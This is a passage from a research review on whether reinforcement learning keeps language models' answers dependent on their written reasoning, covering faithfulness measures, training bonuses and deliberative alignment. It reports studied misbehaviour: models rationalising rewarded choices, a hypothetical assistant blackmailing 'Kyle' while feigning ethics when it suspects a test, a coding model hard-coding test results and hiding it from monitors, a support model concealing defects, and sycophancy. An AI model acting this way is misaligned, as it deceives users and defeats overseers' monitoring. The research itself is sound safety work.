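Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of computer-generated problems, with 20,000 examples of each. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 of them. The two measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

The written reasoning changed in different ways on different tasks. On geometry problems, the model tended to write out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines met. When the task was to mirror and crop a grid of numbers, its accuracy could improve while its reasoning shrank to a general plan. In the most extreme case, another model, Llama 3.2 3B, was solving a number puzzle called futoshiki, and by the end of training its entire reasoning was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the instructions.

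To test whether the reasoning helped at all, the researchers repeated the training with instructions to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote reasoning were on average about 5 points less accurate than the models that didn't, while on the remaining tasks they were 18 points more accurate. The low-scoring reasoning is therefore unlikely to have contained many decisive early steps that the measures missed, since models that wrote no steps would then have done worse on those tasks.

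The pattern fits the mechanism, and so does a further test on the hardest level of a set of competition math problems. In that test, training raised accuracy from 11 to 56 percent, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Accuracy rose by 45 points, so a 50-point gain isn't a general threshold. Tasks with higher CIR or SR before training also tended to have higher values afterwards, with correlations of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR.

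### Teaching the reasoning first

Yu and colleagues then took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. Most were puzzles or operations on grids or binary numbers. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write step-by-step solutions, as if for a student, and fine-tuned the model they were studying on the steps without the final answers. After that, they ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

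| Worked solutions used first | CIR at the end | SR at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy stalled at about 30 percent without the worked solutions and reached roughly 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets. The reward was the same in every row, so outcome-based training doesn't inevitably detach answers from reasoning. The original model probably wrote useful steps too rarely for the reward to reinforce them. Once fine-tuning had made such steps common, they earned rewards, and reinforcement learning strengthened them. (The researchers also raised both scores without worked solutions, by adding CIR or SR to the reward.)

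This is only partly encouraging for developers who train a model on reasons before they train it on outcomes. Working through a grid step by step produces the right grid, but reasoning about the ethics of a request may not improve the score on whatever the later training rewards. In that case, nothing in the later training would keep the model's choices dependent on its reasons.

### Inserting a bad argument

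*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026), a benchmark from Seoul National University, suggests the opposite about fine-tuning. It contains 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code, law and the review of scientific papers. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a believable but flawed argument for a specific wrong answer. The researchers pasted this argument into the start of the tested model's reasoning, so that the model would continue as if it had written it.

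Their analysis covers only cases where the argument contradicts the conclusion the model had reached by itself. The model passes if it meets three conditions:

1. In its ordinary response, the reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion.
2. In the response with the inserted argument, each part either agrees with what came before or explains what was wrong with it.
3. The argument changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer.

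Twelve open-weight models passed about half the time. The pass rate was 24 percent on code and 28 percent on mathematics, compared with 70 percent on legal questions. Han and colleagues also compared versions of two models from different stages of training.

| Stage of training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning | 58.7% | not tested |
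| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

In both families, the pass rate fell by more than 10 points between fine-tuning and the final model. Han and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning rewards text that is coherent throughout, while reinforcement learning mostly rewards format and a correct answer. To check this, they scored responses by four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using a reward for step-by-step reasoning from an open reproduction of R1. Incoherent responses scored slightly higher on average (0.67) than coherent ones (0.63).

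Across the twelve models, most failures were on the second condition. A typical case is a silent correction, in which the model reads a bad calculation, says nothing about it, and gives the right answer anyway. This is a real failure, because the answer doesn't follow from the written reasons. The third condition is more questionable, because a model that points out the flaw and returns to its original answer also fails. Reinforcement learning that made a model better at catching mistakes could therefore lower its score.

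### More useful reasoning, less need for it

Two studies from late 2026 found that reinforcement learning made written reasoning more useful. In one, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) compared three training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers. The first model had gone through supervised fine-tuning, the second also through training on preferred replies, and the third also through reinforcement learning. Dalton had all three models answer using each model's reasoning. All three were more accurate with the third model's reasoning, and it made little difference which model was reading. The later training had apparently improved the model's written reasoning more than its ability to use reasoning it was given. However, the models may have just copied answers already stated in the reasoning.

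The evidence that the third model depended more on its reasoning is weaker. Writing out the steps raised its accuracy from 86.9 to 93.1 percent. On the 290 problems where the first and third models can be compared directly, reasoning added 2.4 points for the first and 6.2 for the third, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.255). These figures also leave out responses that never finished. The third model often failed to stop writing, and only 63 of its 128 six-digit problems were usable.

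Dalton also blocked the models from attending to particular sentences as they continued the third model's reasoning. Hiding a sentence that used a carried 1 had about as much effect as hiding a random sentence, presumably because the sentence before it had usually stated the carry. When Dalton hid both, the third model got the relevant digit wrong significantly more often than when a random pair was hidden. The first model showed a similar but less certain effect. A separate measure of sensitivity to statements about carries had already risen after the preference training, so reinforcement learning can't explain all of the increase.

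In the image-rating study by Li, Zhu and colleagues, the trained models wrote reasoning that helped the untrained models rate images, but they relied less on their own reasoning than the untrained models did. Swapping in reasoning about a different image ruined the untrained 7-billion-weight model's ratings. The same swap lowered agreement with people's ratings only from 0.89 to 0.81 after training with a reward for accurate scores, and from 0.93 to 0.92 after training with a reward for ranking images correctly.

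The 32-billion-weight model remained more dependent on its reasoning than the smaller model. Before training, the swap cut its agreement from 0.58 to about zero; after training, it cut agreement from 0.82 to 0.39. Li, Zhu and colleagues point out that they tested how models use reasoning when giving a rating, not how reasoning affects training. Producing reasoning may well have helped the smaller model learn to rate images, even if it barely used that reasoning afterwards.

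### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the tasks differ. A model rating an image can look at the image again, so its rating need not depend on what it has just written. On a hard competition problem, a model may be able to reach the answer only by working through the steps. Addition falls in between, since Olmo's final model correctly answered 87 percent of the sums it completed without reasoning. The effect of difficulty that Jia and Mu found also appears within a single multiple-choice format. Gemma 2 9B followed inserted errors in 7.5 percent of continuations on high-school psychology questions and 53.7 percent on questions about global facts.

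Results also differ between models, but they don't follow a simple rule. After training, the larger image model depended more on its reasoning than the smaller one did. In Yu and colleagues' study, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended with low CIR and SR on most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model's SR generally improved, but its CIR still ended near zero on some tasks.

The studies also measure different things, which probably explains why fine-tuning before reinforcement learning looks helpful in one study and harmful in another. CIR tests whether a model's answer depends on steps it wrote itself, while *RFEval* tests how it responds to somebody else's bad argument. A model that calculates carefully and distrusts mistakes could score high on the first and low on the second. Yu and colleagues also trained their models on the tasks they tested, with and without prior fine-tuning, whereas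 Han and colleagues compared released models whose developers had changed the data along with the method. If Han's version of Olmo went through the same stages as Dalton's, preference training accounts for some of its decline.

Yu and colleagues' experiment is therefore the best evidence on what the reward does by itself. It suggests that outcome-based reinforcement learning tends to preserve or strengthen a model's dependence on its reasoning when the reasoning earns reward that the model couldn't get without it. The training doesn't have this effect on reasons that are appropriate but don't help the model earn more reward.

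### Whether models admit to using hints

Reinforcement learning can also change which cues affect a model's answer. Li, Zhu and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to their prompts. They repeated it eight times for most images people liked and wrote it once for most images people disliked. The model learned to use prompt length as a cue. Its agreement with people's ratings was 0.89 when the pattern held and 0.59 when the researchers reversed it. A control model trained with the same sentence assigned at random stayed at about 0.82 in both cases.

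Training could make a model ignore a cue as well. Before training, the model scored the same image 0.82 points higher on average when it saw a fake preliminary rating of 4.5 rather than 1.5. This gap almost vanished after training in which the fake ratings didn't predict the right score, and grew to 1.37 points after training in which they usually did. Training rewarded the use of any cue that predicted the right score, whether or not anyone would accept it as a reason.

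Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied whether such training makes models' written reasoning more likely to reveal the hints they use. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on various subjects, rewarding only correct answers and proper format. At intervals they gave the models questions with hints, and another model judged from the reasoning whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers the judge correctly identifies multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identifies, so 80 percent and 70 percent give 0.56. The table shows how much the score had risen at its peak in the first 300 training steps, and how much it then changed by step 800.

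| Training data | First 300 steps | Steps 300 to 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Following precise instructions | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four | +0.15 | +0.09 |

Most of the improvement came early, although using the highest early score exaggerates this somewhat. Anthropic's 2025 work on hints found a similar early rise followed by a plateau. The gains depended on the training data. Training on science made Qwen3-4B's reasoning considerably less informative on tests of code, while training on following precise instructions helped most consistently. Training the smaller model on problems it could rarely solve led to much lower scores than training it on easy ones (0.21 compared with 0.39), perhaps because it received so few rewards to learn from.

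A model that mentions hints more often doesn't necessarily rely more on its reasoning. In these models, higher scores on the hint test went with more attention to the prompt and less attention from the answer to the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that a model could report a hint accurately because it keeps attending to the prompt, while its reasoning has little effect on the answer. But attention is only indirect evidence of influence. When the researchers altered the conclusion at the end of the reasoning, the versions of Qwen3-4B with higher hint-test scores were generally more likely to change their answers to match. The smaller model showed no consistent relationship between the two outside tasks like mathematics.

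### Arguing for the rewarded choice

In these experiments, the reward and the instructions favor the same behavior. But a developer may reward one kind of behavior in training and ask for another when the model is in use. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, created this conflict by training copies of Llama 3 8B to write reasoning and then an answer. They rewarded one copy for complying with harmful requests. They rewarded others for recommending the riskier of two options, the safer option, a smaller immediate payoff, or a larger later one. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every prompt, and the researchers trained it on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones.

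They then gave each model a short constitution that called for the opposite behavior and had it reason through the principles before answering. As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and less. They usually reinterpreted its principles so that these seemed to support the choice that training had rewarded, rather than ignoring them. One model, told to favor long-term benefit, recommended the immediate payoff because "I may not even need it in a year". Another concluded that a racist essay would do good because it would make people angry, which would lead to social change.

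Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for reasoning toward a conclusion one already wants. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rate each response from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated), and the ratings rose over training in all five settings. Gemini's rating was within one point of a researcher's on 46 of 50 sampled responses. Motivated reasoning appeared whichever preference the training rewarded. A model trained to prefer safe options made excuses for caution when its constitution called for risk, and a model trained to prefer risk did the opposite.

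Nobody had rewarded the models for making excuses, and the constitutions didn't appear in training. Training had made one choice much more probable, and the prompt then required the model to discuss principles that opposed it. A model that had learned to write reasoning compatible with its answer could make that choice and discuss the principles only by distorting them. The main prompt made this easier because it had the model say what it thought the right response was before going through the constitution. With a stricter prompt that left out this step, the models complied more often, but in most settings their compliance still declined over training. The researchers used one small model, ran each experiment once, and trained only on examples that conflicted with the later instructions, which no developer would do on purpose.

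Motivated reasoning can be faithful or unfaithful. The excuse about not needing the money in a year might have caused the model to choose the immediate payoff, in which case it was a faithful account of a biased process. Or the model might have settled on its choice before it wrote anything, which would make the excuse a post hoc justification. Howe and Carroll didn't edit or remove the reasoning, so their results can't distinguish the two, though they believe the models could have made these choices without it.

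The blackmail assistant could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its developer trains it on refusals that explain why coercion is wrong, and later rewards it for keeping projects alive by any means that works. If it then threatened Kyle, it might still write about integrity and the people its actions affect, but to justify the threat, since the project's failure would hurt people too. The later reward would have trained it to defend coercion with the ethical language it learned from the refusals.

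## Rewarding models for using their reasons

The reward in Howe and Carroll's experiments depended only on the model's choice, so a model scored the same whether or not its written reasons had influenced that choice. In 2026 several groups tried to change this by giving the model a bonus when its reasoning passes a test of faithfulness.

### What the bonus could reward

A bonus for faithful reasoning can reward three different things: an answer that depends on the written reasoning, reasoning that names the true cause of the answer, or reasoning that lets a reader predict the model's behavior. A model can achieve any one of these without the other two. If the assistant refuses to blackmail Kyle only because the scene looks like a test, and would send the threat in a real company, then reasoning that gives any other motive for the refusal does not name its true cause.

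The assistant might refuse to blackmail Kyle after writing that the threat would coerce him, but go ahead if someone deleted that sentence. Its refusal then depends on the sentence. But if it wrote the sentence only because it suspected a test, and didn't mention that suspicion, a reader would wrongly expect it to refuse in a real company.

The model might instead list a dozen considerations, including that the scene looks like a test, and refuse just as often without the list. The list would include the true cause of the refusal, but a reader couldn't tell which of the twelve considerations mattered.

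Or the model might write that it refuses whenever all the incriminating emails arrive in the same minute. If emails arrive this way in tests but never in real companies, a reader can use that sentence to predict the model's behavior perfectly. But the timing isn't why the model refuses, and deleting the sentence wouldn't change its behavior.

### Cutting and shuffling the reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues rewarded dependence by adding CIR, their measure of how much the answer's probability changes when the reasoning is cut short, to the outcome reward:

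reward = outcome + β × CIR

In other runs, the researchers added SR to the reward. SR measures whether another model can get the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question. With a weight of 1, either bonus generally raised both scores, and accuracy stayed close to what the outcome reward achieved alone. A model could inflate its SR score by copying the question into its reasoning, but the score still rose when they deleted any paraphrase of the question before scoring.

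Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, found a problem with the CIR bonus. Because cutting the reasoning short removes information, a model can make its answer more sensitive to cuts by leaving out reasoning that would help settle the answer. They trained Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, on two kinds of puzzle. Its reasoning averaged 1,890 tokens with the outcome reward alone and 316 with the CIR bonus, and only 30 percent of the shorter reasoning explicitly derived the answer. A bonus for following inserted mistakes made the model correct itself less often.

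Their alternative keeps every line of the reasoning and changes only the order:

1. Split the reasoning at its line breaks.
2. Shuffle the lines twice, avoiding orders too close to the original.
3. Have a frozen copy of the untrained model calculate how probable the answer is after the original reasoning and after each shuffled version.
4. Subtract the shuffled average from the original score.
5. Rank the correct attempts at each question by this difference, and give a bonus to those at the top and a penalty to those at the bottom.

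In symbols, with ℓ again standing for the average log-probability per token:

CRoS score = ℓ(answer | question, reasoning) − average ℓ(answer | question, shuffled reasoning)

If four attempts are correct, their ranks become −1, −1/3, +1/3 and +1, and the researchers multiply these by a fixed weight. Wrong attempts get no bonus. The table compares models trained with different bonuses. Sycophancy here is the tendency to go along with a hint.

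| Bonus added to the outcome reward | Accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles | Acknowledges hints it followed | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37.0% | 20.2% | 10.6% |
| None | 41.8% | 18.8% | 13.9% |
| CIR | 34.2% | 10.7% | 19.1% |
| SR | 43.8% | 13.3% | 10.6% |
| Following inserted mistakes | 43.0% | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| CRoS | 46.8% | 34.0% | 21.8% |

CRoS solved three percentage points more of the test puzzles than SR, or 15 of 500. The difference in acknowledging hints is much larger. The CIR bonus lowered accuracy by only two points on the kinds of puzzle used in training, which roughly fits the earlier finding that it preserves accuracy, but on unfamiliar puzzles it left the model less accurate than before training. Although the bonus was meant to reward dependence, it also made the model less likely to name a hint it had followed, and so less likely to name the true cause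 of its answer.

The CRoS model followed hints about twice as often as the untrained model. On a benchmark of unanswerable questions, it declined to answer 64.9 percent of the time, down from 70.2 percent. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that an answer that depends more on the reasoning is also more easily influenced by whatever gets into the reasoning, and that this may be unavoidable.

The CRoS score is also an imperfect measure of whether the trained model uses its reasons. A frozen copy calculates the score, so the score shows whether the order of the lines affects the copy. The trained model could choose its answer first, write a well-ordered argument for it, and still get the bonus.

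### Dropping one step

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) propose a more direct reward. During training, a program drops a random step from the reasoning. The model gets a reward if its answer changes and a penalty if the answer stays the same. A second version sets a minimum for the average divergence between the answer's probabilities with and without the dropped step, and corrects any update that would push the divergence below that minimum.

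They tried both versions on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 200 grade-school math problems. The average reward was −0.14 for the basic method and −0.13 with the floor, compared with −0.34 for a reward based only on correct answers. They didn't measure how many steps the trained models needed, but call for future work to test this.

The researchers set the floor for V at −0.05, which could never have an effect because V can't be negative. V stayed at about 0.0000035, which means that dropping a step hardly changed the answer's probabilities. By the paper's proxy for dependence, the model barely used its individual steps.

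The reward also penalizes some good reasoning. If a model calculates a sum and then checks it, removing the check won't change a correct answer, so the model loses reward for having checked.

### Reasoning that other models can follow

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method called REMUL. The model in training, called the speaker, writes its reasoning and an answer. A program cuts the reasoning off after 25, 50 and 75 percent of its lines, and three listener models each continue all three partial versions to an answer without seeing the speaker's answer. The speaker earns a point for each of the nine continuations that reaches the same answer it did, even if that answer is wrong.

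Training on this reward alone lowered accuracy. Also rewarding correct answers during the same training didn't solve this, because the two rewards seemed to cancel each other out. The researchers therefore trained for correctness separately. They fine-tuned a small set of additional weights on the right answers, left the reasoning out of the loss, and merged these weights into the speaker.

The table gives averages for Qwen3-14B over four sets of reasoning problems. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 on a truncation test. A higher score means the model needs more of its reasoning before it can answer correctly.

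| Training | Accuracy | Credits the hint when it changes the answer | Needs its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 51.3% | 65.9% | 0.43 |
| Correct answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 0.39 |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 0.48 |
| Crediting hints only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 0.39 |
| REMUL | 53.0% | 68.4% | 0.46 |

REMUL kept most of the accuracy gained from training on correct answers, and its reasoning did slightly better on both tests than the original model's. The separate training for correctness undid some of the model's dependence on its reasoning that training for listener agreement had produced.

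The model trained to credit hints did so far more often than any other, but it relied on its reasoning less than the original model did. It also may not have learned to name the cause of its answers very well, since the researchers detected credit by looking for certain words.

Listener agreement shows that other models can predict where the reasoning is going, but it doesn't directly measure dependence. In this case dependence mostly rose as agreement did, but fell slightly on a set of murder mysteries.

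### A bonus that any text can earn

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, report an attempt that failed. They had Qwen3-8B follow group conversations and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. For example, it might speak up because the group has accepted the wrong deadline. Their reward was:

reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

Dependence is 1 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision, and 0 otherwise. A correct decision therefore earned 1.3 if it depended on the reasoning and 1 if it did not, while a wrong decision earned nothing.

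The bonus didn't make the model's decisions depend more on what its reasoning said. This is probably because the model speaks almost every time when it doesn't reason, including at 98.9 percent of the points where it should stay silent. Cutting its reasoning short pushes it back toward speaking, whatever the reasoning was about. A model can therefore earn the bonus if its decisions depend on whether there is any reasoning text, even if the content makes no difference.

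To separate the two, the researchers replaced the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length. Cutting the untrained model's reasoning in half changed 27.7 percent of its decisions, which looks like substantial dependence. But filler changed 40.3 percent, so disrupting the format is enough to change many decisions. The effect of the content is the difference between the two:

content dependence = 40.3 − 27.7 = 12.6 points

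Half of the real reasoning preserved the original decision 12.6 percentage points more often than filler did. The researchers repeated this test after three training runs with each reward.

| Training | Content dependence, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| Correct decisions only | 4.6, −7.0, 11.0 |
| Correct decisions plus the bonus | 8.0, 11.0, 6.3 |

No trained model scored higher than the untrained one. Runs with the same reward differed so much that comparing a single run of each could have made either reward look better. The decisions didn't clearly improve either.

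The bonus may also have had little chance to work, because the training algorithm learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same prompt. In about 15 of every 16 groups of attempts, all the attempts earned the same reward. A longer run with more varied attempts reduced that share to about 3 in 16, but the model's decisions were still no better.

The CIR bonus has the same weakness, since it also cuts the reasoning without comparing the result with filler. Rewarding only dependence on the reasoning's content would be an obvious fix. Mendi and Bent suggest such rewards but haven't tested one.

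### Reasoning that lets a reader predict behavior

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward reasoning that helps a reader predict what the model would do in a different situation. In the main version, the two situations are the same question with and without a hint:

1. The model answers both versions and writes its reasoning.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning and answer for the hinted version and predicts the answer to the other one.
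3. If the prediction is wrong, the original model rewrites its reasoning to say that the hint influenced it, and tries up to ten times to write something that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more probable and the misleading reasoning less probable.

The model also has to avoid attributing its answers to hints that had no effect, because that would also mislead the simulator. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12 percent of the hint's effects before training and 87 percent afterwards, with false alarms below 3 percent. Accuracy usually fell by one or two points.

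In one example, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable for a person to eat the last donut after their husband had said he was saving it, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion in its reasoning, but then argued for no on other grounds and never said that the opinion had influenced it. After training, the model was just as willing to please the user but said that it was doing so. It argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no.

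This fits the method's aim, since Hase and Potts don't try to change which evidence the model relies on. They also don't test whether the answer depends on the admission. Many of the training explanations were rewritten after the model had answered, so the model could have learned to admit the hint's influence without using that admission to reach its answer.

The improvement carried over to new hints that favored an answer, but much less to hints against one. In a test on Qwen3-235B, the combined score for catching real influences and avoiding false alarms rose from 34 to 72 percent for hints favoring an answer, but only from 53 to 57 percent for hints against one. The simulator's accuracy rose by about two points at most when the second question was a related one instead of the same question without a hint.

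Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, don't need a simulator or a hint. They sample several attempts at each prompt and check whether each answer is more probable after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts:

reward = [log p(answer | prompt, own reasoning) − log average p(answer | prompt, reasoning from each attempt)] ÷ answer length

Suppose there are two attempts, and the one-token answer from the first has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other attempt's reasoning. The average is 0.5, so the reward for the first attempt is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 after both, the reward is zero.

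A model could raise this reward by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its answers. To discourage this, the researchers limit how much the trained model's answers can differ from the original model's when both are given the same reasoning. They also cap the reward for reasoning that is already informative, so that training focuses on less informative reasoning.

They tested the method on a coding model that had learned to cheat and hide it. At first, the model passed the visible tests by hard-coding the expected results in 86 percent of cases, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught 1.4 percent of these. After training with the method, it cheated in 27 percent of cases, and the monitor caught 37 percent of these. A control model rewarded for writing equally long reasoning still hid nearly all of its cheating.

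Cutting the coding model's reasoning short also affected its output more after training than before. For a different model, tested on three benchmarks of harmful requests, training made the reasoning more useful to monitors predicting whether a reply would be safe, but it didn't increase the reasoning's measured influence on the reply.

### How far this extends to moral choices

The studies that most directly reward a model for depending on its reasons used puzzles, arithmetic, logic and decisions about when to speak. Only the methods based on prediction have been tested much on moral questions.

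Hase and Potts used two parts of ETHICS, a set of moral judgment questions, and on both parts the simulator became much better at detecting the influence of hints. The results with related questions were weaker. On questions about justice, seeing the reasoning as well as the answer raised the simulator's accuracy by 1.5 points before training and 3 points afterwards. On everyday moral questions, the simulator improved because the model's answers had become more consistent, not because its reasoning had become more informative.

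Anwar and colleagues came closest to testing dependence on moral reasons. They had gpt-oss-20b judge moral anecdotes from a set called SCRUPLES, and used resampling to find passages in its reasoning that changed the probability of its final answer by more than 10 percentage points. The table shows how many pieces of reasoning contained at least one such passage, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

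| Prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15% (8 to 22) | 18% (11 to 26) |
| With a cue favoring one answer | 24% (16 to 33) | 32% (23 to 41) |

The intervals overlap a great deal. The reasoning also roughly doubled in length, which gave it more chances to contain an influential passage, and such passages made up a smaller share of the text after training. Even after training, most of the moral reasoning contained no passage that passed the threshold, although resampling can miss a reason that the model would have written again.

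The same researchers also studied a customer-support model that had learned from documents to hide product defects. After training with their reward, it denied known defects in 25 percent of cases instead of 56 percent, and its reasoning had more influence on its answers. The reward made no reference to honesty. The result is an average over two runs that differed greatly, but it extends the evidence from judgments about other people's behavior to the model's own conduct.

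None of these studies started with a model trained on rationales for its values, or gave an agent a reason to blackmail someone. Some of the rewards would also need changes to suit moral reasoning. The steps of a calculation usually have to come in order, but an assistant can mention Kyle's interests before or after the company's policy, so shuffling its reasons might have little effect even if both matter. Dropping one reason at a time has a worse problem, because an assistant with two sufficient reasons to refuse would still refuse after losing either one, and the reward would penalize it for that.

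## Whether written safety reasoning decides refusals

OpenAI uses deliberative alignment to train some of its models to recall the company's safety policies in their chain of thought and apply them before answering. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the method and reported results for OpenAI's o1 model. The method is the clearest case of training a model to act on stated reasons, because the reasons are the developer's actual rules, they come before the decision, and OpenAI wants the model to use them in deciding.

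### How deliberative alignment works

OpenAI blames two things for unsafe answers and needless refusals. Earlier models had to answer at once, and they had to infer the rules from examples. Their developers had often written the rules down, but used them only to label or score replies, so the model in training never saw them. Deliberative alignment teaches the rules directly:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
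2. Put the safety policy that fits each request into the system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of a conversation), and have the model reason about the policy and reply.
3. Have a scoring model that can read the policy rate the results, and keep the good ones.
4. Delete the policy from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the requests, reasoning and replies.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same scoring model for part of the reward.

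After step 4, the model has to recall the policy from its weights. In OpenAI's published example, a user asks in a simple code for help evading the police. The model decodes the request, notes that the user is trying to trick it, goes through the policy on illegal behavior, and refuses.

Like other training on reasons, the fine-tuning in step 4 doesn't force the refusal to depend on the policy. Reinforcement learning would probably strengthen the connection only if reasoning about the policy earned extra reward.

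OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policies, because o1 is also a reasoning model and GPT-4o isn't. OpenAI later used the method to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people it serves. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that training o3 to reason about a set of anti-scheming principles before acting cut its rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 percent. OpenAI cautions that the trained models may also have become better at noticing tests.

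Jin, Wu and colleagues (*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, 2026) made a more controlled comparison. They fine-tuned two open-weight models on replies to the same 500 harmful requests. One version learned a bare refusal, another learned reasoning that cited detailed rules, as in deliberative alignment, and a third learned reasoning based on a few simple rules and example cases. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests that two automatic methods, A and B, had reworded to get past the models' defenses.

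| Training | Llama 3 8B, A | Llama 3 8B, B | Deepthought 8B, A | Deepthought 8B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.4% | 19.4% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Bare refusals | 37.1% | 9.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Reasoning from detailed rules | 38.0% | 15.0% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Reasoning from simple rules and cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Training on bare refusals worked better than training on reasoning from detailed rules in every column, but it also made the models much more likely to refuse harmless requests, presumably because a model that sees only refusals in training learns to refuse in general. Training on cases reduced helpfulness less than training on detailed rules. Reasons therefore seem to have helped the models distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, which a count of refused harmful requests wouldn't show. Jin and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models'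 decisions depended on the reasoning they wrote.

### Predicting a refusal before the reasoning

The earlier finding that most refusals stay the same without written thinking comes from *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, a Princeton study from June 2026. The researchers also tried to find when the decision forms. They studied four open-weight reasoning models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained with deliberative alignment.

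The researchers recorded each model's internal activity at the first token of its thinking. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to predict whether the final reply would be a refusal. They measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen compliant reply. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The probes reached 0.84 to 0.95 on examples they hadn't been trained on. A classifier that saw only the first word the model wrote did little better than guessing, so the probes were using information in the internal activity that the word didn't carry.

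The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply near the end of the prompt. This fits the model deciding as soon as it has read the whole request. But the probe could also be detecting how dangerous the request looks, which would predict the outcome even if the model hadn't decided yet. The comparison with the first-word classifier doesn't rule this out, because that classifier wasn't given the request.

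The researchers next tested how much the rest of the thinking mattered. For each request, they had the model write eight separate traces (complete pieces of reasoning), cut each one off after 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of its length, and sampled eight final replies from each cut. If q is the share of those eight replies that refuse, their measure of disagreement is:

continuation variance = average of 4q(1 − q)

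The measure is 0 if all eight replies agree, 0.44 if one differs, and 1 if they split evenly. After a fifth of the thinking, the average was below 0.2 for every model, so all eight replies must have agreed for most of the cut traces. The researchers conclude that the outcome rarely changes after that point and that the model is mostly completing what it has started.

This measure could miss some changes, though. If all eight replies refused after 20 percent of the thinking and all eight complied after 100 percent, the measure would be zero both times. In most of the models, longer thinking did tend to make compliance more common, for both harmful and harmless requests.

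### Changes of mind on the page

A model often seems to waver when it reasons about a request. It might write that the request looks dangerous, then that the user probably has a good reason for it. Three language models labeled each sentence of the reasoning as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance or neutral. Between 15 and 34 percent of reasoning traces switched between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance at least once.

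For each switch, they sampled 100 final replies from the text before it and 100 from the text after it. In about 74 percent of cases the outcome was already settled before the switch, meaning that at least 95 of every 100 replies were on the same side. Most switches had no statistically significant effect. When a switch did have one, the replies nearly always moved in the direction of the new stance. The averages per trace differed considerably between models:

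| Model | Switches | Switches with a significant effect | Share with an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 8% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 1.43 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.66 | 0.14 | 21% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.32 | 0.09 | 28% |

GPT-OSS-20B switched least often in its reasoning, but its switches were the most likely to affect the reply. Deliberative alignment may have tied its decisions more closely to its reasoning, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute this to the method. Even in GPT-OSS-20B, most apparent switches did not measurably change the reply.

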